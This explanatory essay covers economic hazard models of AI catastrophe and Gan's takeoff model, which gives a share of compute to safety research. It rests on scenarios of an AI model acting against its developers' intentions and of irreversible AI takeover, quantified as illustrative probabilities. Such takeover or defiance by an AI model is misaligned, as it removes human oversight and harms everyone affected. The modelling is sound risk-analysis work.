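# Hazard models in which safety research speed is bought with compute

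## What is a hazard model, and what sets the speed of safety research in the older ones?

A hazard model describes a danger by its rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given month or year if it has not happened already. Actuaries use such models for deaths, and engineers use them for machine failures. A few economists have applied them to the risk that advanced technology, particularly AI, causes an irreversible catastrophe. In most of their models, the danger rises as technology becomes more capable and falls as people learn, through safety research, how to make it safe. For AI, safety research means work on getting AI models to pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them.

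When human researchers do all of this work, its speed depends on how many of them there are and on the passing of time. AI systems can do some of it too, and they run on compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that a developer can use. The newest hazard models are meant to estimate how much safety a given share of the chips produces if AI systems do most of the safety research. They keep most of the structure of the older models and replace the part that produces safety, so it helps to understand the older ones first.

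### Hazard rates, and two ways for danger to build up

The monthly hazard rate is the probability that the catastrophe happens this month, given that it hasn't happened already. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, which results in a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

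The answer is a little under 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the danger in December counts only if the world got through November. This difference matters mainly when the hazard is large. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for example, means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A policy that halves the hazard in every month lowers that chance only to 50 percent, a reduction of one third.

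Gan distinguishes two kinds of risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from having a model of a given capability in the world. It builds up per month, because the longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up per unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

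Some invented numbers show why this matters for anyone who wants to slow down. Suppose developers take twelve months to climb from one capability level to the next, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month along the way and a step hazard of 0.05 for the climb. The cumulative hazard is 0.17, or about a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. Now let them take twenty-four months. The state part doubles to 0.24, the step part stays at 0.05, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 25 percent. A complete pause does suspend step risk, but only until development resumes, and state risk continues throughout. (Stopping for good is another matter, since it avoids the later steps altogether.)

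On this accounting alone, a temporary slowdown only does harm. To justify one, something useful has to accumulate in the extra months, and in these models that could be safety. A model's assumption about where safety comes from therefore matters a great deal.

### Safety as something to buy

The simplest models have no safety research. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. The only decision is how long to let the AI run. Jones's rule is to continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. For an average American today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and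 being alive to enjoy it matters more.

How fast it climbs depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, and the results are very sensitive to this. Under logarithmic utility, where extra consumption loses value slowly, society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the chance of extinction to one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should run the AI for 4.5 years, for a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent chance of extinction. At a higher yearly hazard of 2 percent, society should shut the AI down at once in both cases. Jones describes the hazard values as "completely made up", so the pattern is more informative than the specific numbers.

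The hazard in that model is fixed, so people can stop exposing themselves to it but cannot reduce it. Jones lists safety investment among the model's omissions, and adds that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, addresses that omission. In this model, AI arrives regardless, and society faces a single risk at the end of a period of about ten years. Society chooses beforehand how much of its income to spend on reducing that risk, which is 1 percent in the baseline. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The calculation values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US regulation, and gives no weight to future generations.

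The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. Each year of GDP spent halves the removable risk, so about a third of it is left, and the total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This return looks better when the risk is priced the way regulators price other dangers. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

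Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also drew them at random ten million times. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the draws and nearly always zero in the rest, where the risk was low or spending hardly reduced it. Jones let spending a year's GDP remove anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows about the return on safety spending. A reader who accepts the rest of the model but is pessimistic enough about that return can still conclude that optimal spending is zero.

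This model treats safety as a flow of spending against a one-time risk. Money spent in year one counts the same as money spent in year nine, and once the risk has passed, there is no later danger that the findings could reduce. Safety can instead be treated as a stock, a body of results that keeps lowering later hazards. Hiring a night guard is a flow because the protection lasts only while the guard is on duty, whereas learning to build a better lock adds to a stock. A stock gives a reason to hurry that a pure flow does not, because a result obtained by March lowers the hazard in every month after.

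### Safety as the work of human scientists

An earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016), had already modeled safety research as work done by people. It begins by treating research as a game of Russian roulette. Each round will probably make people richer but has a small chance of killing them, and players who are rich enough stop playing. Because research also produces vaccines and anti-lock brakes, Jones then moves to an economy with two kinds of ideas, those that raise consumption and those that save lives. Society has to divide its scientists between the two kinds of ideas, and its workers between making consumption goods and making life-saving goods.

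Scientists produce life-saving ideas according to a standard formula from growth theory:

new ideas per year = (scientists in the field)^λ × (ideas already known)^φ

The exponent λ is at most 1, so doubling the number of scientists at most doubles their output, and usually does less because they get in each other's way. The exponent φ is below 1, so even if old ideas help people find new ones, the stock of ideas can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if the number of scientists keeps growing too. If the shares of scientists in each field stay fixed, the stock grows in the long run at λn/(1−φ), where n is the population growth rate. Population growth therefore limits how fast safety research can grow in the long run. As people get richer, they value survival more, and scientists move towards life-saving work. Jones mentions that a society might accept consumption growth of 1 percent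 when 4 percent was feasible, in exchange for more safety.

Jones's mortality rate applies to individuals, who buy their own protection. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft of what became a 2020 working paper, carries the machinery over to catastrophes that would end civilisation for everyone at once. Such a danger depends on totals, since a nuclear winter follows from the number of warheads and not from warheads per head. It also comes from the same economic activity that makes people rich. The hazard equation is

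hazard rate = constant × (total consumption)^ε × (total safety output)^(−β)

Here ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1 percent, and β is the percentage by which it falls when safety output rises by 1 percent. Aschenbrenner's illustration uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. With those values, doubling consumption alone raises the hazard by 32 percent, and doubling safety output alone lowers it by 19 percent. Doubling both raises it by 7 percent. Halving the hazard through safety output alone takes a tenfold increase in that output.

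That 7 percent means that a world which grows while spending a fixed proportion of its effort on safety becomes steadily more dangerous, until catastrophe is certain. (If β were larger than ε, the hazard would fade away even with fixed proportions.) But people can change the proportions. Aschenbrenner sets the simulation's "today" at a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, with some 95 percent of workers making consumption goods. As consumption grows, extra safety becomes worth more to people than extra consumption, so workers move into safety, and scientists follow later. The hazard keeps rising for a while because economic growth still outweighs the shift. Once the shift outweighs growth, the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for the cumulative hazard to stay finite, which gives civilisation a positive chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

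Economists call the same rise and fall in pollution a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous middle stretch the "time of perils." The curve appears only if people tire of consumption quickly enough and ε doesn't exceed β by too much. If the gap is too wide, the hazard grows faster than safety research can reduce it, even with nearly everyone working on safety. Aschenbrenner considers this a real possibility. At the low end of published estimates for the returns to research, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 would be enough. There is little evidence to settle the matter. Aschenbrenner looked for good data on safety spending and found none, and either exponent could change from one century's technologies to the next.

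Safety in this model depends on both a stock of ideas and a flow of work. The ideas persist once found, but they lower the hazard only when workers use them to produce safety goods. If all those workers switched to making consumer goods, the protection would disappear.

### Whether faster technology lowers total risk

One result of Aschenbrenner's model is that faster growth during the time of perils raises the hazard at first and still improves the odds of long-run survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a new paper under the old title, strip the argument down. Let the hazard depend only on the level of technology, A, and let technology pass through every level once. The cumulative hazard is then a sum over levels, each weighted by the time the world spends there:

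cumulative hazard = ∫ hazard(A) × (time spent per unit of A) dA

If society moves through a dangerous range of technology levels twice as fast, that range contributes half as much risk. This is state risk again, since the danger depends on how long society stays in the range. Standing still is the worst choice because a constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that throws the world back to 1924. Each year might well be safer than a year today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would go wrong. If no future technology level is safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so moving faster does not make it more likely.

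Step risk complicates this. If every dangerous experiment carries its own fixed risk, faster progress only brings the experiments forward without changing their total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, faster progress adds risk. The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025, revised January 2026) weighs the two effects and concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage from the paper, quoted in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), adds that step risk can put a ceiling on that rate, but the rate stays positive while any state risk exists.

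The 2024 version has a counterexample that bears more directly on how far this carries over to AI than the headline result does. Suppose the hazard is technology multiplied by a vulnerability factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1+t)², no matter how fast technology advances. The factor might represent safety tools and policies that improve independently of technology. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1, and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If technology grows like the square root of 1+t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival falls to 14 percent. If it grows faster than 1+t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible.

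Halting technological progress is the best available policy if safety improves only with time, but it makes catastrophe more likely if safety improves with technology or with the wealth that technology brings. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly assume the second case. Their planner gives up more consumption for safety as society gets richer, and can do so immediately. People who want to slow AI down usually have something closer to the first case in mind, with a small field of researchers who need years, so much of the disagreement over pace is about what makes safety research go faster.

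None of the older models contains a safety input that can double in months. In the papers that include scientists, safety research speeds up when the population grows or when scientists change fields. Aschenbrenner's simulation has the population growing at 1 percent a year, which doubles the supply of researchers in about 70 years, and its charts cover 1,600 years. Moving scientists into safety is quicker, but eventually there are no more to move. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), installed compute doubles every six months, so a developer that keeps a constant 5 percent of it for safety research doubles its safety compute in that time without hiring anyone.

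Jones comes close to this idea at the end of the 2025 paper, asking whether to tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. But the research there is still bought with money rather than with compute.

A faster input need not favour safety, either. Jones and Aschenbrenner both give safety research and consumption research the same exponents, Jones to keep the source of the results easy to see and Aschenbrenner for lack of evidence that the two fields differ. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader raised AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. A model that leaves out compute and uses the same research formula for both fields cannot represent that concern. In Gan's models, compute builds a stock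 of safety knowledge, and a developer or a regulator chooses how much of the compute to allocate to it.

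## What changes in the equations when safety knowledge is bought with compute?

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by how far it lowers the hazard. Published papers would be easier to count, but a paper may protect nobody. The hazard at any moment is e^(−S) times what it would have been with no safety knowledge, so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard at every later moment. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured real research this way. The measure is still useful because competing beliefs about what speeds up safety research can be written as different formulas for the growth of S.

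### Four laws for the growth of safety knowledge

The simplest belief is that safety research takes the time it takes. Each month adds the same amount:

growth of S per month = σ

This is the calendar law, where σ is safety productivity, the knowledge that a month of research adds. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes something close to it. In its model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction until it deploys a superintelligent system, and deployment carries a one-off risk that shrinks exponentially as people wait. For illustration, if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and waiting cuts the deployment risk by 10 percent a year, waiting improves the odds of survival until the deployment risk has fallen to about 1 percent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also accounts for safety progress when choosing a deployment date,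 and concludes that, for the people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

Under the calendar law, extra chips and staff don't produce safety knowledge any faster, so a developer that wants more of it by the time a dangerous model arrives has to delay the model. Delay can also raise total risk, because state risk builds up during the added months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a case in which delay always raises it. If state risk is the same at every capability level and there is no step risk, the hazard on a given date doesn't depend on capability, so finishing later only adds months of exposure.

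A second belief is that people set the speed:

growth of S per month = σ × (researchers ÷ usual number of researchers)^λ

The exponent λ comes from Jones's formula for new ideas, which Aschenbrenner adopted. If λ is one half, doubling the number of researchers speeds up learning by 41 percent. A government or developer can therefore speed up research by training and hiring people, or by moving them from other fields, but only as fast as people can learn the work.

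The last two laws put compute where the researchers were. They suit a world in which AI systems do most of the research, or in which researchers have plenty of ideas and wait for chips to test them on. One version counts the safety share, s, which is the fraction of the developer's installed compute that it uses for safety research. The usual share is s0:

growth of S per month = σ × (s ÷ s0)^α

The other version counts the amount of safety compute, which is the share multiplied by installed compute, K. If K is 1 at the start, the formula is

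growth of S per month = σ × (s × K ÷ s0)^α

In both, α gives the returns to extra compute. If α is one half, it takes four times the compute to double the speed.

Under both the share law and the amount law, a developer can speed up safety research by moving chips from other work, without delaying anything or hiring anyone. The laws differ when the developer's total number of chips grows. If it doubles its chips and keeps the same share on safety, its safety research goes no faster under the share law, but 41 percent faster under the amount law with α at one half.

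A proposed limit on the total number of chips would slow capability research but not safety research under the share law, and would slow both under the amount law.

### Gan's model, equation by equation

Gan's own law mixes the calendar law with the share law in a model of a single AI developer. The model covers a takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. Capability, F, is 0 at the start of the period and 1 at the end. On the comparison path, which Gan calls full speed, the developer divides its compute as usual, nothing slows it, and the period lasts 18 months.

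That length and the overall level of danger both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All the model's figures therefore follow from that group's judgments and Gan's further assumptions, and are not estimates of the real risk.

The first equation divides the chips:

x + s + i = 1

A share x of compute goes to capability research, meaning training runs, experiments and the AI systems that carry them out. A share s goes to safety research, and a share i runs existing models for customers. At full speed, x is 50 percent, s is 5 percent and i is 45 percent. Any increase in s has to come from x or i.

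Installed compute grows exponentially:

K = e^(Gt)

Time t is in months, and G is (ln 2)/6, so compute doubles every six months and is eight times as large after 18 months. Gan takes this growth as given, so it continues even if the developer stops capability research altogether. Safety research can continue too, which matters a lot in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's paper about pauses agreed between countries.

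Capability rises at a pace that depends on the compute used for capability research and on how good the current models are at research:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The function φ(F), which represents AI speeding up AI research, rises tenfold over the takeoff period, so the same chips do research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Together with the growth of compute, this raises the pace at full speed 28-fold. Capability grows slowly for a year, passes the halfway mark at about month 15, and gains the other half in the last three months.

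Growth in compute shortens the delay caused by cutting the research share. Reaching F = 1 takes a fixed total of research effort. At a constant share, effort per month doubles every year, so the total by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed, F reaches 1 at month 18, when this quantity is 1.83. A developer that halves its research share accumulates effort at 1/√2 of the rate, so it finishes when the quantity reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, at about month 22. The delay is about four months. With no growth in compute, it would be seven and a half months.

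Safety knowledge grows according to

growth of S per month = σ(F) × y(s)

The learning multiplier y(s) equals 1 at the usual safety share and rises with the share. Safety productivity σ could depend on how capable the models are, but Gan's baseline holds it at 0.0861 per month. Gan fits this value to another of the AI Futures Project's risk judgments. With this value and the usual share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard, and a year removes 64 percent.

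The last equation gives the hazard:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is state risk and k(F) is step risk. Multiplying k(F) by the pace gives a monthly figure. Safety knowledge lowers both risks in the same proportion. During a pause, only state risk remains, and it shrinks as knowledge accumulates.

At full speed, the hazard rate starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20. It can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. If the final rate held for a whole month, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−1.20), or about 70 percent. Without any safety knowledge, the final rate would be 5.6.

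Adding up the hazard level by level, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, brings the equations together. For a constant safety share,

H = ∫ [h(F) ÷ pace + k(F)] × e^(−σ × y(s) × t(F)) dF

where t(F) is the month in which the developer reaches capability F and the sum runs from F = 0 to F = 1. Delay enters this formula twice. It raises t(F), which gives knowledge more time to build up before each level, and it lowers the pace, which stretches out the exposure to state risk. A larger safety share raises y(s), and if the chips come from customers, it leaves the pace and all the dates alone.

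Gan's assumptions about safety knowledge are rather optimistic. In Jones and Aschenbrenner's formula, a fixed number of scientists lowers the hazard by a percentage that shrinks each year. In Gan's model, a constant safety share removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month, however much researchers have already found. The model also assumes that what they learn from weak AI models protects fully against strong ones.

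Gan tests that last assumption by adding a term that makes knowledge lose value as capability rises. If half of the initial protection is gone by the end of the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises to 87 percent, from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent.

### The learning multiplier

Gan's formula for the multiplier is

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s ÷ s0)^α

The parameter ψ is the fraction of learning at the usual share that needs no dedicated compute. Gan's example is what a developer learns from studying models it has already deployed. The remaining fraction, 1 − ψ, uses compute with returns α. Setting ψ to 1 gives the calendar law, and setting it to 0 gives the share law. Gan's baseline sets both ψ and α to one half by assumption.

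If the usual share is 5 percent, doubling it to 10 percent gives 0.5 + 0.5 × √2, or 1.21, so learning speeds up by about a fifth. The table uses the same formula for other shares and also shows the time needed to halve later hazards, 0.69 ÷ (0.0861 × y).

| Safety share | Learning multiplier | Months to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16.1 |
| 5% (usual) | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
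| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

A developer can raise its safety share to 55 percent by stopping capability research and giving those chips to safety. If it also cuts off every customer, safety research has 20 times its usual compute, but the speed multiplier rises only to 2.74. A developer that gives safety no chips still learns at half the usual speed. In this model, moving the safety share to either extreme therefore changes research speed less than many safety researchers would probably expect.

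Both features come from the chosen parameters. If ψ stays at one half and α is 1, so that the compute-using part grows in proportion to compute, full commitment multiplies learning by 10.5. If α is 0.2, it multiplies learning by 1.4. If ψ is raised to 0.9 and α stays at one half, it multiplies learning by about 1.35. Gan's law is then close to the calendar law, and a developer can speed up learning only slightly by committing more compute.

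The baseline also assumes that safety research responds less to compute than capability research does. Near the usual share, 1 percent more safety compute speeds up safety learning by (1 − ψ) × α percent, which is a quarter of a percent, while 1 percent more capability compute speeds up capability research by ε percent, which is half a percent.

### The same 18 months under different laws

To see how much the laws differ, suppose nothing changes the dates, so the takeoff period lasts 18 months in every case, and σ is always 0.0861. This is only an illustration, because Gan fits that value for the mixed law only, and someone who believed another law would fit a different one.

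Under the calendar law, S reaches 0.0861 × 18 = 1.55 by the end, whatever the developer's safety share. Since e^(−1.55) is 0.21, the final hazard is 21 percent of what it would have been with no safety knowledge. Under Gan's mixed law with a safety share of 10 percent, each month adds 1.21 times as much to S as under the calendar law, so S reaches 1.87 and the final hazard is 15 percent of that no-knowledge level. Under the share law, with ψ at zero and α still at one half, doubling the share multiplies learning by √2, so S reaches 2.19 and the final hazard is 11 percent of that level.

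The amount law takes one more step to calculate because learning speeds up during the 18 months. In Gan's version, half of learning needs no compute and stays at its ordinary rate, while the other half grows with the square root of installed compute. At a constant 5 percent share, the first half contributes 0.5 × 18 = 9 months of ordinary learning. The second half starts at the same rate, but its rate doubles every year, so it contributes 0.5 × (2^1.5 − 1) × 12 ÷ ln 2, or 15.8 months. The total is 24.8 months of ordinary learning in 18 months, which brings S to 2.14 and the factor to 0.12.

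| Law | Safety share | S after 18 months | Factor on later hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | any | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| Researchers double over the period, λ = ½ | – | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| Mixed (Gan's baseline) | 10% | 1.87 | 0.15 |
| Share only (ψ = 0) | 10% | 2.19 | 0.11 |
| Mixed, compute-using half grows with √K | 5% | 2.14 | 0.12 |
| Mixed, compute-using half grows with √K | 10% | 2.70 | 0.07 |

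The factors apply at the end of the takeoff period, and a larger share takes time to lower the hazard. Under the mixed law, doubling the share lowers the hazard by only 5 percent after three months, compared with the usual share, and by 27 percent after 18 months. The delay matters less in Gan's scenario because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the difference is largest. If the early models were the dangerous ones, the same extra compute would reduce the total danger much less.

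Doubling the number of researchers gradually over the period has about the same effect as doubling the safety share on the first day. A developer can probably move 5 percent of its chips more easily than it can double a field of specialists in 18 months, which is much of the appeal of treating safety as something compute can produce. That appeal depends on AI systems being able to do the specialists' work.

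### Whether the share or the amount counts

In the row of the table where the developer does nothing special and keeps the usual 5 percent share, letting the compute-using half grow with installed compute lowers the factor from 0.21 to 0.12. That is a bigger improvement than the mixed law gives for doubling the share. If only the share counts, however, the developer's safety teams learn at the same speed throughout the period, even though they have eight times as many chips at the end as at the beginning.

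Gan's baseline makes the second assumption, unlike the older models, in which the number of scientists matters rather than their share of the population. The baseline also treats safety research differently from capability research, whose speed depends on the amount of compute, x × K.

One can defend this assumption by supposing that safety experiments need more compute as models grow. If total compute grows eightfold and checking a new model takes eight times the compute that checking the old one took, a constant share allows the same number of checks. The argument is reasonable for work that has to run on the newest and largest models, but weaker for AI systems that read, reason and write code for safety research, because eight times the chips would run roughly eight times as many of them, just as they would for capability research.

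In a hypothetical case, one developer has ten times as many chips as another and gives 2 percent of them to safety, while the smaller one gives 20 percent. Both use the same amount of safety compute, so under the amount law they learn equally fast. Gan's baseline formula, however, gives the smaller developer a multiplier of 1.50 and the larger one 0.82. Taken literally, the formula implies that the smaller developer learns almost twice as fast with the same amount of safety compute. Gan's model has a single frontier and was never meant to rank developers, but a regulator applying one required share to companies of different sizes would need to know which law is closer to the truth.

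Gan reports that when the speed of safety research depends on the amount of compute it uses, the probability of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent, with the underlying danger of the models held fixed. The risk falls because safety research's usual 5 percent share of compute amounts to more chips over time, and so produces more research each month, without any change in policy.

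Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes a different comparison. It adjusts the danger so that full speed carries a 75 percent probability under either law, which removes the advantage the amount law gives to doing nothing. A rule that moves compute from customers to safety research then lowers the probability by 29 percentage points if the share counts and by 44 points if the amount counts.

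The choice of law matters even more if safety research turns out to be weak. If σ were a tenth of its fitted value, the knowledge that Gan's baseline produces in 18 months at the usual share would take ten times as long, or 15 years, under the law in which the share counts. If the compute-using half instead grows with the square root of installed compute, the same knowledge would take about 51 months, compared with 14 months at the fitted value. Exponential growth in compute makes up for much of the weakness, but only if compute keeps doubling every six months for more than four years, by which time the developer would have about 350 times as many chips as at the start.

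Better models might also make safety research more productive, however the chips are counted. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In the baseline, better models make capability research ten times as productive over the takeoff period but have no effect on the productivity of safety research.

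Even so, adding such a gain has only a modest effect. When Gan lets σ triple over the takeoff period, the final stock of knowledge, S, is only 37 percent larger (2.13 instead of 1.55). This is because the models spend most of the 18 months near the bottom of the capability range, and only a few weeks remain once they are good enough to help much.

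## How much does a larger safety share lower the chance of catastrophe?

Gan's percentages come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. One of the post's proposals is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how much existential risk each AI company creates, and the government would require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

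To show where such a limit might come from, the group gave numbers "for the sake of example". In the example, assessors judge that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap in place, that chance could fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three leading companies, a 40 percent chance comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and the same uncertainty applies to Gan's results.

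### How a risk judgment becomes a speed of research

The two probabilities don't by themselves determine how fast safety research works. Gan gets a speed from them by treating the risk cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, the developer's best model stays at its initial capability, safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute, and compute doesn't grow. The developer then follows the full-speed path a year late, with an extra year of safety knowledge. The fitted σ is the value at which this year brings the chance of catastrophe down to exactly 40 percent:

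0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) ÷ σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The right side is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe. The first term on the left is the cumulative hazard from running the initial model for a year. The model's state risk starts at 0.00235 a month and shrinks as knowledge accumulates. The second term is the full-speed cumulative hazard of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability, multiplied by the fraction of that hazard that remains after the extra year of research.

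The solution is σ = 0.0861, which means that 8.3 percent of later hazard is removed per month. The two terms are then 0.018 and 0.493. Because the first term is so small, σ depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two cumulative hazards, and dropping that term changes σ only to 0.083. The fitted value is therefore equivalent to assuming that a year of safety research, at the usual share, removes a little under two thirds of later hazard.

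Gan credits the whole reduction to an extra year of research, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. This is a generous reading of the blog post, because the AI Futures Project also expects a risk cap to give companies a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model, to choose safer but less efficient designs, and to spend more on monitoring. σ would be 0.060 if the same pause lowered the probability only to 50 percent, and 0.117 if it lowered the probability to 30 percent.

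| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's judgments | 18-month takeoff period; 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed; about 40 percent under a risk cap; about a year for a rival to catch up |
| Gan's assumptions | The 40 percent comes from a 12-month pause; compute doubles every six months; the usual shares are 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers; half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has square-root returns; half of the danger is state risk; three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range; the danger ends with the takeoff period |
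| Values fitted to match these | Safety productivity σ; the overall level of hazard; the constant that makes capability research finish in month 18 |

Evidence supports some of the assumptions. For the growth of compute, Gan cites Anthropic, whose quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure doubled every six months in the year to mid-2026, rising from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. Gan calls this a fast case, because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers and spending is not the same as chips.

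### When the danger falls

Nobody has measured how hazard depends on capability, so Gan works backwards from an assumed pattern of hazard at full speed. In that pattern, the total probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and each unit of capability gained at the end of the takeoff period is nine times as dangerous as one gained at the beginning. Gan then removes the protection that ordinary safety research would have provided by each date, which leaves the danger of the models themselves.

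That underlying danger is very large, since the same models would bring the chance of catastrophe to 99.6 percent if safety research produced nothing. In this scenario, the usual 5 percent safety share and the learning that needs no compute already lower that chance a great deal, and the question is how much further a larger share would lower it.

The ninefold rise puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range, which is covered in the last three months. Half of the danger falls in roughly the last five weeks. The chance of catastrophe over the first year is only about 15 percent.

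### Taking compute from customers

In Gan's main comparison, the developer raises the safety share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent for the whole period and lowers the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so every capability arrives on the same date as at full speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

With nearly three times the usual safety compute, the learning multiplier is 1.36, so safety knowledge grows by 0.031 more each month than on the full-speed path. The hazard is 17 percent lower than on that path after six months, 31 percent lower after a year, and 43 percent lower at the end of the period. The average reduction is 38 percent when each month is weighted by its hazard on the full-speed path. Cumulative hazard therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.860, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.860), or 57.7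 percent.

The odd-looking share of 14.8 percent follows from a limit on what customers lose, which Gan calls the service budget. The value of services in any month is the square root of model quality times customer compute, discounted at 3 percent a year. Because of the square root, customers who lose 22 percent of their compute lose only 11.5 percent of the value. With a constant customer share i, and no change to capability research, the loss is

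loss = 1 − √(i ÷ 45%)

Under Gan's standard budget, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received at full speed during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months of average service in that period. Over five years, the same loss is less than 0.4 percent of all services, because much better models running on far more chips serve customers after the takeoff period. Gan measures services with an index and doesn't translate it into revenue or GDP.

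The square root is an assumption about how much customers mind losing compute, and it affects how large a safety share the budget allows. If the value of services fell in proportion to compute, the same 11.5 percent budget would allow a safety share of only 10.2 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 64.7 percent.

Gan also tries budgets three and six times as large. The table gives the constant share that each budget allows, and the lowest risk Gan found when the developer can spend the same budget unevenly over time.

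| Service budget | Customer share | Safety share | Risk with constant share | Risk with best timing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The first 10 percentage points added to the safety share lower the risk by 17 points, while the last 15, from 30.7 to 45.7 percent, lower it by fewer than 10. The gains shrink because each extra chip produces less knowledge than the one before, and each further unit of knowledge has less hazard left to remove. Meanwhile, customers lose more value with each unit of compute moved to safety, because they value each unit more when they have less left.

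Under the same equations, a constant safety share of 10 percent leaves a risk of catastrophe of about 65 percent, and a share of 20 percent leaves about 51 percent. If the developer cut off all its customers and gave safety research half of all compute, the risk would still be about 29 percent. In this scenario, redirecting customers' compute to safety research can remove a large part of the danger, but it cannot make full-speed development safe.

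### Why the same compute does more early on

The last column of the table shows the effect of timing. At the smallest budget, the best timing lowers the risk by almost another seven points, to 51 percent, without reducing customers' services any further. A constant share would have to be about 20 percent to reach the same risk, and customers would lose 18 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent.

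Raising the safety share early lowers the risk of catastrophe more than raising it late, and customers lose less. Suppose the developer raises the share to 14.8 percent for six months and keeps it at 5 percent the rest of the time. If it does so in the first six months, the risk falls from 75 to about 68 percent, and customers lose about 2 percent of their takeoff-period services. If it waits for the last six months, the risk falls only to about 71 percent, and customers lose nearly 7 percent.

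Safety research done early removes more risk because a result from the third month protects almost the whole takeoff period, while one from the seventeenth protects only the last few weeks. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, because the developer has few chips and its models are weak. By the end of the period, compute has grown eightfold and model quality tenfold. A given share of compute is then worth about 8.6 times as much to customers as at the start, after discounting.

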